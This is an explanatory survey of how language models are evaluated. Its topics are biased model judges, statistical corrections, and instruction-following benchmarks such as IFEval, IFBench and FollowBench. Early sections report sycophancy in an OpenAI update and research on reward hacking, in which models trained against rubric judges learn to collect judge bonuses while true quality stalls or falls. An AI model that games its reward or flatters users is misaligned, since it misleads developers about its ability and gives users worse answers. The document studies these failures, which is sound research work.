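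The user trial was a weak check because the update had been trained partly on the same kind of approval. If people rate agreeable replies highly, as they did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, that preference will raise both the reward in training and the trial results. The expert testers were right this time, but they may also have had doubts about earlier updates that turned out well. OpenAI doesn't report how often such doubts are justified.

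The cause is also uncertain. OpenAI had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and each had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In 2026, OpenAI found a clearer cause for a less harmful problem. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) notes that the habit did not show up as a drop in any test score. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured such metaphors. That personality wrote 2.5% of responses but produced 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response of all other modes combined. Further training then spread the habit to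 other modes. A gradual drift towards shallow or overconfident answers would be much harder to notice than mentions of goblins, which are easy to count.

### Training against a model judge

Researchers can study such failures more closely in small models they train themselves. In a common method, a model judge marks each response against a checklist, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no part in the training, then marked the same responses against the same checklists.

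With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Among medical criteria for which the model had gained credit since the previous check, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that this kind of divergence is informative because a judge that is too generous by a fixed amount will overrate a model throughout training, but can't make its scores rise while a better judge's scores fall.

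On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving and reached 0.316.

Even the better judge didn't ensure better answers. The panel preferred the trained medical model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklists, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the checklists' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

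No people compared these responses, and the researchers trained each version only once. The panel's members may have preferred the original because they share a bias, but a bias toward longer answers is an unlikely explanation because the trained model's answers were much longer.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a case in which the training judge was giving credit for missing content. One small model first learned by imitating a larger model's complete answers, and another by writing its own drafts with word-by-word guidance from the larger model. The researchers then trained both with the same judge. When they told the judge to credit only content that was present, the imitating model's score on science questions fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the guided model's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

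The second model's small drop in score is weak evidence that its answers were sound. The researchers regraded only the responses that a keyword search had flagged, which were 75.2% of the first model's but 1.7% of the second's, so the second model's score could hardly change. In a separate comparison, another judge graded every response strictly. The second method still led, but by much less, with scores of 0.735 to 0.682 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.829 to 0.815 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

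In ordinary training, several biases act at once and nobody knows a response's true quality, so it is hard to isolate a cause. For *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known biases in a judge. The judge gave a bonus to any response with a chosen feature, such as a particular word, and the researchers also tracked the score without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the other two, it did not learn to exploit the bonus.

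One planted bias reduced the model's score on a test of instruction following to 23.7, compared with 33.3 after the same training without the bias. But on ArenaHard, where a model judges the responses, the model trained with the bias scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. A developer who relied on ArenaHard would have thought the biased training was better.

These experiments show that a judge's bias can cause the damage, but the researchers chose the biases and the size of the bonus. The result of six out of eight therefore can't be used to estimate how often real training goes wrong. Published failures can't be used for that either, because companies can report only the problems they notice and may not report all of those.

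Some training runs have had better results. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), checklist training improved answers slightly according to two judges that were not given the checklist. Their average score rose from 0.743 to 0.755 in one setup. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that checklist scores rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while responses became a third shorter. Style and format improved most, some factual criteria remained unmet, and a check with a different judge was inconclusive.

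The choice of judge also affects the result. In a third paper called *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with each of five judges and found that the final scores varied substantially. Simply averaging the judges' scores didn't beat the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and discarding responses on which the judges strongly disagreed beat it on both HealthBench and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers.

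## What statistics allows a biased judge to show

Model judges cost so little that a researcher can collect 10,000 verdicts as easily as 100. The extra verdicts average out random errors but not bias, which favours the same system every time.

Suppose systems A and B are equally good, so each gives the better answer to half of the requests. A judge recognises A's better answers 85% of the time but B's only 70% of the time, perhaps because A writes at greater length. A wins when the judge correctly picks its better answer and also when the judge fails to recognise B's:

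0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.575

With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance in the choice of requests, runs from about 48% to 67%. Because that includes 50%, a careful researcher would call the result undecided. With 10,000 comparisons, the interval shrinks to between 56.5% and 58.5%, and A looks like the certain winner. Asking the judge again doesn't help either, since *Reliability without Validity* found judges that were almost perfectly consistent when repeated but still had order bias.

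A judge that makes many mistakes can be safer than this one if it makes them at the same rate for every system. If it recognised each system's better answers 70% of the time, two equal systems would tie, and a system that was better on 60% of requests would win 54% of comparisons. The judge would understate the better system's lead but still rank it first. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, simulated a judge that had the right answer to only 60% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. It ranked models almost perfectly. Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of the questions correctly, got the ranking of the ten best models badly wrong.

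Uneven mistakes can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models against its own answers. Models X and Y both get those 80 right, and X gets 5 more right while Y gets 10 more. The judge disagrees with X on 5 questions and with Y on 10, so it scores X at 95 and Y at 90, although their true scores are 85 and 90.

A judge with a high agreement rate can still rank systems wrongly. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with 85% agreement can overrate or underrate a system by up to 15 points. If it overrates one system and underrates another, it is sure to rank them correctly only when the true gap is more than 30 points. Real judges are probably far from this worst case, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell how far.

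### Correcting for known error rates

If the researcher knows how often the judge recognises each system's better answers, the bias is easy to undo. Let θ be the true share of requests on which A is better, and let *q*_A and *q*_B be the two recognition rates. The share of comparisons that A appears to win is

*p* = θ*q*_A + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*_B)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*_B − 1) / (*q*_A + *q*_B − 1)

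In the example, this is (0.575 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50, the correct answer. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges and adds a confidence interval. To estimate the two rates, people label a calibration set, a sample of items that the judge has also scored.

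The direction of the bias depends on how often A is really better. This judge overrates A when A is better on fewer than two thirds of requests and underrates it when A is better on more. If A were really better on 80% of requests, it would appear to win on only 74%.

The correction matters most for rare behaviour. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of whether frontier models seek power, applies it to the share of runs that a model judge flags. Suppose a model seeks power in 1% of runs, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of harmless runs. The judge would flag 5.85% of all runs, nearly six times the true rate. The formula recovers the 1%, but only if the false alarm rate is accurate. If the researchers had measured it as 4% instead of 5%, the corrected estimate would be 2.15%, more than twice the true rate.

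Lee and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini to judge six older models. They calibrated on a random 10% of the comparisons, tested on the rest and repeated this 100 times. The correction brought the average bias close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals spanned 18 to 27 percentage points, too wide to separate models of similar strength.

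Much of that width comes from having few human labels, which raises the question of why researchers shouldn't use the labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels. If the judge is equally good at recognising both kinds of answer, it must be right at least 85.4% of the time, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

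### When the error rates don't carry over

Lee and colleagues show that a developer can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them on new data with a different share of good answers, as long as the judge's chance of recognising a good or bad answer stays the same. That chance often changes. Suppose the developer had calibrated the judge on easier questions, where it recognised the better answer 95% of the time when it was A's and 90% of the time when it was B's. The corrected result would be (0.575 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.56, and A would still appear to lead.

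Reusing the rates for a different system can be worse than making no correction. Suppose A also faces system C, which is equally good, and the judge recognises the better answer 80% of the time, whichever system wrote it. A's raw win rate is 50%, which is correct. Applying the rates from the contest with B changes it to (0.50 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.55 = 0.36.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points, so the correction increased the error and made the wrong result look certain.

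The cause is that the formula divides by Youden's *J*, the sum of the two recognition rates minus 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The division multiplies any mismatch in the error rates by 1/*J*, which is about 1.8 for the judge of A and B and 10 for a judge with a *J* of 0.10. Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

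Fiedler therefore asks researchers to report *J* for each model and the difference between models, and to make weaker claims when *J* is low or the difference is large. These checks can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. In mathematics the results of the checks were fairly good and the two models were nearly equal, yet the shared correction still put Gemma behind by 6 to 9 points, depending on the judge. Both models are small, and Fiedler chose the two subjects for contrast, so the biology result is not typical. But the judges in earlier experiments reacted to length, formatting and their own models' style, all of which differ between systems, so unequal error rates are probably common.

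*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in a constrained estimate of the result and can allow those rates to vary between kinds of output. Constraints should help most when human labels are scarce, because they can exclude extreme estimates, but a wrong constraint would introduce a new bias.

### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers can also correct a judge without estimating its error rates. In prediction-powered inference, the judge scores a large set of items and people label a small random sample of them. The researchers then measure how far the judge's average is from the human average on the sample, and subtract that difference from the judge's average on the large set.

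In the running example, the judge prefers A in 57.5% of 10,000 comparisons. People label another 200 comparisons from the same source and prefer A in 100 of them, while the judge prefers A in 115. The judge therefore overstates the preference for A by 7.5 points on the sample, and subtracting this from 57.5% gives an estimate that people would prefer A in 50% of comparisons. This correction works even if nobody knows why the judge favours A. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is right on average for samples of any size.

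A refinement gives the judge less weight when its verdicts match the human labels poorly. With no useful judge, it falls back on the human labels alone. The table shows how precise each method would be in the running example, assuming that the 200 labels happen to match the true rates:

| Method | Estimate of A's win rate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 raw verdicts | 57.5% | ±1.0 points |
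| 200 human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Error-rate correction | 50% | ±10.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±6.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 50% | ±5.8 points |

Only the most precise figure is wrong. The error-rate correction is less precise than the 200 human labels alone because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates and does not use how often people preferred A. With weighted prediction-powered inference, adding the 10,000 verdicts to the human labels reduces the margin of error by only about a sixth.

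The labelled sample has to resemble the data being scored. If A had been better in 75% of the labelled comparisons, the judge would have seemed 3.75 points too harsh on A, and the corrected figure would have been 61%. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction because it tolerates a change in the share of good answers. Their objection applies when a team reuses old labels. If the team instead labels a fresh random sample for each system, the sample resembles the data by design. However, no sampling plan can make a judge's error rates equal across systems.

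Fiedler found that the weighted method worked best on the biology questions. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead, at 14.9 points with one judge and 13.7 with the other, when the true lead was 4.8. When a judge is this poor, the method relies mostly on the human labels, and both estimates were too high by similar amounts. The most likely explanation is that the labelled questions happened to suit Gemma.

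### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. A team that would need 1,000 labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it, however many verdicts the judge gives.

The proof assumes that every verdict is yes or no, such as right or wrong, and that people label a random sample. It also assumes that the correction treats the judge as a black box, without modelling which requests are hard for it. "No more accurate" means that the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. This condition makes most sense for tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

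The first step uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be, to show that nothing beats the weighted method in the last row of the table. Its benefit depends only on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the true ones. Each human label does the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. In the running example, ρ² is 0.31, so the 200 labels are worth about 290.

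The second step shows that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model. Dorner and colleagues prove this by working through the possible error rates case by case, but an example shows why. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge's verdict is also right on 90. Then at least half of the answers the judge rejects must be right. Approving every answer would give 90 correct verdicts, so if most of the rejected answers were wrong, the judge would be right more than 90 times.

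The judge is most useful if it rejects 20 answers, 10 right and 10 wrong, and correctly approves the other 80. The variance of a yes-or-no score is *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the chance that the answer is right. Before the verdicts, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per answer. Afterwards it is zero for the 80 approved answers and 0.25 for the 20 rejected ones, an average of 0.05. The variance falls by a factor of 1.8, so about 560 labels could replace 1,000. In general, the same reasoning limits this factor to twice the model's accuracy, which reaches two only for a perfect model.

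The saving can also be zero for a judge that looks excellent. If a model is right 95% of the time and the judge approves a random 95% of its answers, the judge's verdicts give no information about which answers are wrong, even though the judge has no bias and agrees with the truth on about 90% of items.

The limit is less strict for comparisons between chatbots. The evaluated model's "accuracy" is then its win rate, which is 50% against an equal opponent. Any useful judge agrees with people more often than that, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the formula with ρ² still does. If the two systems are equal and the judge treats them evenly, each human label is worth 1.2 labels when the judge is right 70% of the time, 2.0 at 85% and 5.3 at 95%. Model judges match people about 85% of the time on MT-Bench when ties don't count, so the practical limit there is also close to two labels.

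Dorner and colleagues found similar results in their data. When GPT-4 judged MT-Bench, the best possible saving approached a factor of two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, the best possible saving was often far below a factor of two, and exceeded it only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Dorner and colleagues also report that earlier studies of such corrections rarely gained the equivalent of more than 50% extra labels.

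A better judge raises the limit. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit becomes four. Today's strongest judges could therefore save many labels when they score smaller models, but they are less likely to do so when they score a new model as capable as themselves.

Other ways around the limit have helped only a little. Letting Llama 3.1 405B give a probability instead of a yes or no made its verdicts more useful, but the factor stayed below two when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Correcting each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately could help in subjects where the judge is stronger than the model, but with Claude judging GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in only six. The most promising exceptions are tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model can't replace many expert labels either.

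### When more than one rating is defensible

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. But one person may find two ratings of the same item reasonable, which is different from two people disagreeing. A comment may be toxic if read as an insult and harmless if read as a joke between friends, and a form that offers only "yes" and "no" forces the rater to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these forced choices can lead researchers to select the wrong judge.

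The forced answers don't reveal what the raters thought. If 60% of raters say yes and 40% say no, they may all be certain. Or only 20% may firmly believe yes, while the other 80% accept both answers and split evenly. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions tell raters what to do when both answers seem reasonable.

This matters because people and models may answer differently when a comment is ambiguous. Suppose people answer "no" whenever both ratings seem reasonable, and a model judge that finds the same comments ambiguous answers "yes". The judge will appear to disagree with people, although it interprets each comment as they do. A worse judge that also answers "no" in ambiguous cases may get a higher score.

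Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They asked each model for a single rating and, separately, for every rating it considered reasonable. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's single ratings, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Mistral Small ranked first when the comparison used the full sets of reasonable ratings. Claude's decisions about which comments to filter out matched people's decisions 30% less well than Mistral Small's did.

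The human side of that comparison is partly hypothetical because the datasets contained only people's forced choices. The researchers had to assume how often a person who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, and they tried a range of rates. The best measures based on forced choices did almost as well as the proposed alternative until that assumed rate reached about 20% to 30%. The study therefore shows that relying on forced choices can lead to selecting a bad judge, but not how often this happens.

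The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and explain exactly when to use it. If that isn't possible, raters can mark every answer they find reasonable, though this takes more effort. For a dataset that already has forced choices, the simulations suggest that collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items recovers most of the benefit.

A judge could also predict how opinion is divided instead of naming a winner. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to estimate the share of people who would prefer the second of two responses. One version earned a reward of 1 − (*p* − *y*)² for each prediction, where *p* is the predicted share and *y* is 1 if a single annotator preferred the second response and 0 if not. If 70% of annotators prefer the second response, the average reward is highest when the model predicts 0.7, so the model can learn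 the split from only one vote per comparison.

For Gemma 2 9B, this training cut the mean squared error of the predictions to 0.076, from 0.126 when the model stated its confidence. Rescaling the untrained model's probabilities with a single number reduced the error to 0.084, so training added little here, though it added more for a Qwen model. The votes also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different personas, which may not disagree the way people do. On another dataset, the trained Gemma matched real annotators' verdicts 73% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did. But this doesn't show whether the predicted percentages match how people's opinions divide, because it only tests which response people preferred.

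## Constraint checks done by program

Statistical corrections for a biased judge need people to label some of the responses, and those people may disagree. Some parts of a request, such as the 20-word limit in FollowBench's question about the moon, don't need a judge. A program can check them with the same result every time, and it costs almost nothing to run.

How impressive a response sounds also doesn't affect a program's check. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) uses program checks instead of a model judge, partly because of a 2024 experiment with a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every prompt. The null model got top scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which both use a model judge.

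### Splitting a request

FollowBench's question about the moon has three parts:

| Part of the request | What can decide it |
|---|---|
| Explain why the moon is visible during the day | A person or a model judge |
| Answer in a table with the columns "Reason" and "Explanation" | A program |
| Keep each explanation to 20 words | A program |

The first part is the task, and the other two are constraints. A program can check a constraint if someone can write a rule in advance that clearly passes or fails any possible response. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, contrast a request for at least 25 sentences with a request for a funny tone, which doesn't specify how funny the response must be.

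A program can check some constraints only with outside data. If a user asks for five Chinese films released before 1990, a program can count the films, but it needs a film database to check each one's country and release date.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of conversations in which users add constraints as they go. One part of it has 10,003 criteria, such as keeping the persona of a tour guide. Programs could check 2,044 of them, about 20%, and a model judge had to decide the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote these criteria to resemble human-written ones, so the share in real requests may differ.

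### IFEval's 25 types of constraint

Zhou and colleagues built IFEval entirely from constraints that a program can decide, which they call "verifiable instructions". The 25 types fall into nine groups:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 6 | Give exactly *N* bullet points |
| Length | 4 | Use at most *N* words |
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word *N* times |
| Letter case | 3 | Use no capital letters |
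| Content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Combination | 2 | Give two responses separated by six asterisks |
| Language | 1 | Write only in a given language |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Adding random constraints to a request like "write an essay" can produce contradictions, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. It also repeats the same phrasing, so a model might do well only because it recognises the wording. The researchers added one to three random constraints to each base request, then used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations. They had a model reword the remaining prompts, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

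The resulting 541 prompts contain 834 constraints, according to *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). Some of the constraints are very easy to meet. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words, though a good answer needs about a dozen.

Each type has one checking function, with blanks for details such as the number of words. The function doesn't have to understand the prompt, because the people who wrote the prompt already know which check applies and what goes in the blanks. A check that a response uses a given word often enough might look like this:

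```
CHECK keyword_frequency(response, keyword, minimum)
    count = 0
    for each word in response, ignoring capitals and punctuation:
        if word is the same as keyword:
            count = count + 1
    if count is at least minimum:
        return PASS
    otherwise:
        return FAIL
```

If the keyword is "moon", this version doesn't count "moonlight", but one that searched for the letters m-o-o-n would. Either choice is reasonable, and the program at least applies the same one to every response. Zhou and colleagues concede that very few constraints are completely free of such edge cases.

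### Four scores from one test

IFEval reports the share of individual constraints that a model met and the share of prompts in which it met all of them. The second share is usually lower. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* reports that one fine-tuned version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B met 647 of the 834 constraints (77.6%) but met every constraint in only 380 of the 541 prompts (70.2%).

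Each of these scores has a strict and a loose version. The strict version checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, so it can fail a response for a trivial reason. Suppose a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the last sentence in bold. The asterisks for bold type are part of the text, so a simple comparison finds no match.

The loose version is meant to avoid failing a response over such details. It can remove the asterisks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and the last line (often "Hope it helps."). Every combination of these removals, including none, gives eight versions of the response, and a constraint counts as met if any of them passes.

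This leniency creates false positives, because a response that is too long may pass once the program drops its first line. The formula also applies to each constraint separately, so a prompt can pass even when no single version of the response meets all its constraints. Suppose a user asks for at least 50 words and no commas, and the model writes "Sure, here it is:" on the first line, followed by 48 words without commas. The full text is long enough but contains a comma, and the text without its first line has no comma but is too short. The loose score counts both constraints as met. Zhou and colleagues therefore use it to supplement the strict score.

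In 2023 the choice between strict and loose scoring made little difference. GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring, and Google's PaLM 2 Small did so in 43.1% and 47.0%.

### IFBench and constraints that models had not seen

Within two years, models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. Such scores could mean that models had become good at following precise instructions, or that they had been trained on IFEval's 25 types of constraint. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that Nvidia's technical report on Nemotron-4 340B describes generating training data from IFEval's list of constraints. To separate the two explanations, they built IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint and 300 prompts, each with one or two constraints.

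The prompts came from real, previously unpublished conversations with chatbots. Some of the constraints are odd, such as writing every *N*th word in French or keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. As in IFEval, each type of constraint has its own checking function, and the scoring has strict and loose versions.

Leading models of early 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. *STAIF* (2026) reports GPT-4.1's strict scores by prompt as 87.8% on IFEval and 38.7% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, learning its particular constraints rather than the general skill of following constraints.

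That is probably part of the explanation, but the researchers also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging. Keeping a ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas, even for a model that has practised neither. A cleaner test would use new constraints no harder than the old ones.

One of their training experiments comes closer to this. They trained a model on IFEval's own constraint types but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. It did consistently worse than a model trained on the test's range, so some of what a model learns is tied to the specific numbers in its training data.

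*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a test in which Dong and colleagues kept IFEval's tasks but varied their presentation, for example by paraphrasing them or adding distracting text. A model got credit for a task only if it passed every variant. Scores fell by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model, and by up to 61.8% for others. Some drop was inevitable under this rule, since a model that passes each of four variants 95% of the time will pass all four only 81% of the time if its mistakes are independent. A drop of 61.8% is much harder to explain that way.

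### Scores in 2026

IFEval now barely separates strong models. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published these scores with its Qwen3.5 models:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.6% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.9% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (an older model) | 87.8% | 51.7% |

Scores range over about 7 points on IFEval and 25 on IFBench. The fairly small Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 64 models on LLM Stats' *IFEval Leaderboard*, with the same 95.0%.

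Models have more room to improve on IFBench, though less than in 2025. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* lists xAI's Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, with Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 both at 82.9%. That lead equals about one of the test's 300 prompts.

Models rank differently on IFBench than on measures of general ability. Ai2 (2026), which built IFBench, reported in May that Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index, but that it and two other Claude models scored only 54% to 59% on IFBench. Models from the same developer tended to have similar scores. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that companies put less training effort into precise instruction following than into coding and tool use, and that this skill rarely improves as a by-product of other progress.

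IFBench has also lost some of its value as a test of unseen constraints. Its 58 constraint types and their checking functions have been public since 2025, so developers can now train on them as they did on IFEval's. The rise in scores from below 50% to 83% is progress on these constraints, but it may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

Published scores are also hard to compare unless papers state which of the four versions they use. *STAIF* reports IFBench scores for GPT-4.1 ranging from 38.7% (strict, by prompt) to 47.5% (loose, by constraint).

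### FollowBench's five levels

IFEval leaves out most of what people ask for, such as a tone, an audience or a topic to cover. FollowBench, which appeared at about the same time, includes these too. Jiang and colleagues sort its 820 instructions into five types of constraint and a mixed group:

| Type | Instructions | What the constraints do |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 125 | Narrow the subject, for example to Chinese films |
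| Situation | 110 | Add background, for example that the user has a small child at home |
| Style | 150 | Set a manner, for example that of Shakespeare |
| Format | 150 | Set a layout or length, for example a table |
| Example | 200 | Give examples to imitate, some of them misleading |
| Mixed | 85 | Combine several types |

FollowBench makes each request harder by adding one constraint at a time. The question about the moon begins with no constraints. Level 1 adds the table, level 2 adds the 20-word limit, and so on up to five constraints at level 5. The 820 instructions come from 164 starting requests, each with five levels. For many of the instructions, GPT-4 or a similar model proposed the next constraint and people selected or corrected it. Two annotators then checked every instruction, and a third settled disagreements.

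An example constraint requires the model to answer a new question in the same pattern as several solved examples. Each level above the first adds one "noise" example that follows another pattern, so the difficulty comes from ignoring distractions rather than meeting more requirements.

### Three ways to count success

Suppose a model responds to *m* instructions with *n* constraints each. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if response *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The hard satisfaction rate is the share of responses that meet every constraint:

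HSR = (1/*m*) × Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ₁ × *s*ᵢ₂ × … × *s*ᵢₙ)

A single 0 makes the whole product 0, so a response gets no credit for coming close. The soft satisfaction rate is the share of all constraints met:

SSR = (1/*mn*) × Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ₁ + *s*ᵢ₂ + … + *s*ᵢₙ)

Take two responses to requests with three constraints each. The first meets all three and the second meets two:

| | Constraint 1 | Constraint 2 | Constraint 3 | Product | Sum |
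|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Response 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Response 2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The hard rate is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, and the soft rate is (3 + 2) / 6 = 5/6, or about 0.83. These correspond to IFEval's scores by prompt and by constraint. Which rate matters more depends on the use. A web form may reject a product description that breaks even one of its rules, while a reader may not mind if a recipe runs a few words over its limit.

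The third measure, consistent satisfaction levels (CSL), counts how many levels in a row a model passes, beginning at level 1, and averages this over the starting requests. If a model passes levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 of a request but fails level 4, it scores 3 for that request. If it fails only level 1, it scores 0.

A low CSL can come from an early slip as well as from a real limit, because a model that fails at one level doesn't always fail at the higher ones. Jiang and colleagues report a "failure consistency" of only 42.2% for GPT-4, so it often failed a request and then succeeded on a harder version.

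### The part that still needs a judge

Nearly half of FollowBench's instructions are open-ended and have no reference answer, so GPT-4 judges the responses to them. FollowBench therefore only partly avoids the problem that Jiang and colleagues identified in quality scoring, because the judge answers a narrower question but is still a model.

The question about the moon is in this half. A program could count the words in each explanation, but FollowBench classes the request as open-ended question answering and leaves it to the judge, GPT-4. FollowBench shows GPT-4 how the request changed from level to level, and GPT-4 identifies the added constraints and answers yes or no for each. Without this history, GPT-4's agreement with the experts in the test described earlier fell from 88% to 79%.

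Even a small error rate matters when a response has to meet every constraint. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten IFEval constraints at once. The programs passed 21.3% of responses on all ten, while a model judge passed 65.7%. If every constraint were equally likely to pass, independently of the others, these figures would imply pass rates of about 86% and 96% per constraint. Overestimating the pass rate for each constraint by ten points can therefore triple the share of responses judged to meet all ten.

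Results also depend on the choice of judge. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses FollowBench for constraints that code can't verify, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the original FollowBench scores. On the judged part of ComplexIF, changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average, although the ranking of models stayed nearly the same.

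### FollowBench's first results

Jiang and colleagues tested 13 models in 2023. Their results are now mainly of historical interest:

| Model | Hard rate, one constraint | Hard rate, five constraints | Soft rate, five constraints | CSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.7% | 61.9% | 72.3% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3% | 53.2% | 67.1% | 2.9 |
| Qwen-Chat-72B | 73.8% | 39.9% | 56.0% | 2.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 59.9% | 37.9% | 53.2% | 2.1 |
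| ChatGLM3-6B | 60.9% | 21.4% | 45.0% | 1.6 |

Every model did much worse with five constraints than with one, but GPT-4's hard rate rose from 70.8% with three constraints to 73.9% with four. With only 164 requests at each level, that rise could easily be chance. The top-ranked version of GPT-4 was also the judge, so self-preference may have helped it on the open-ended half.

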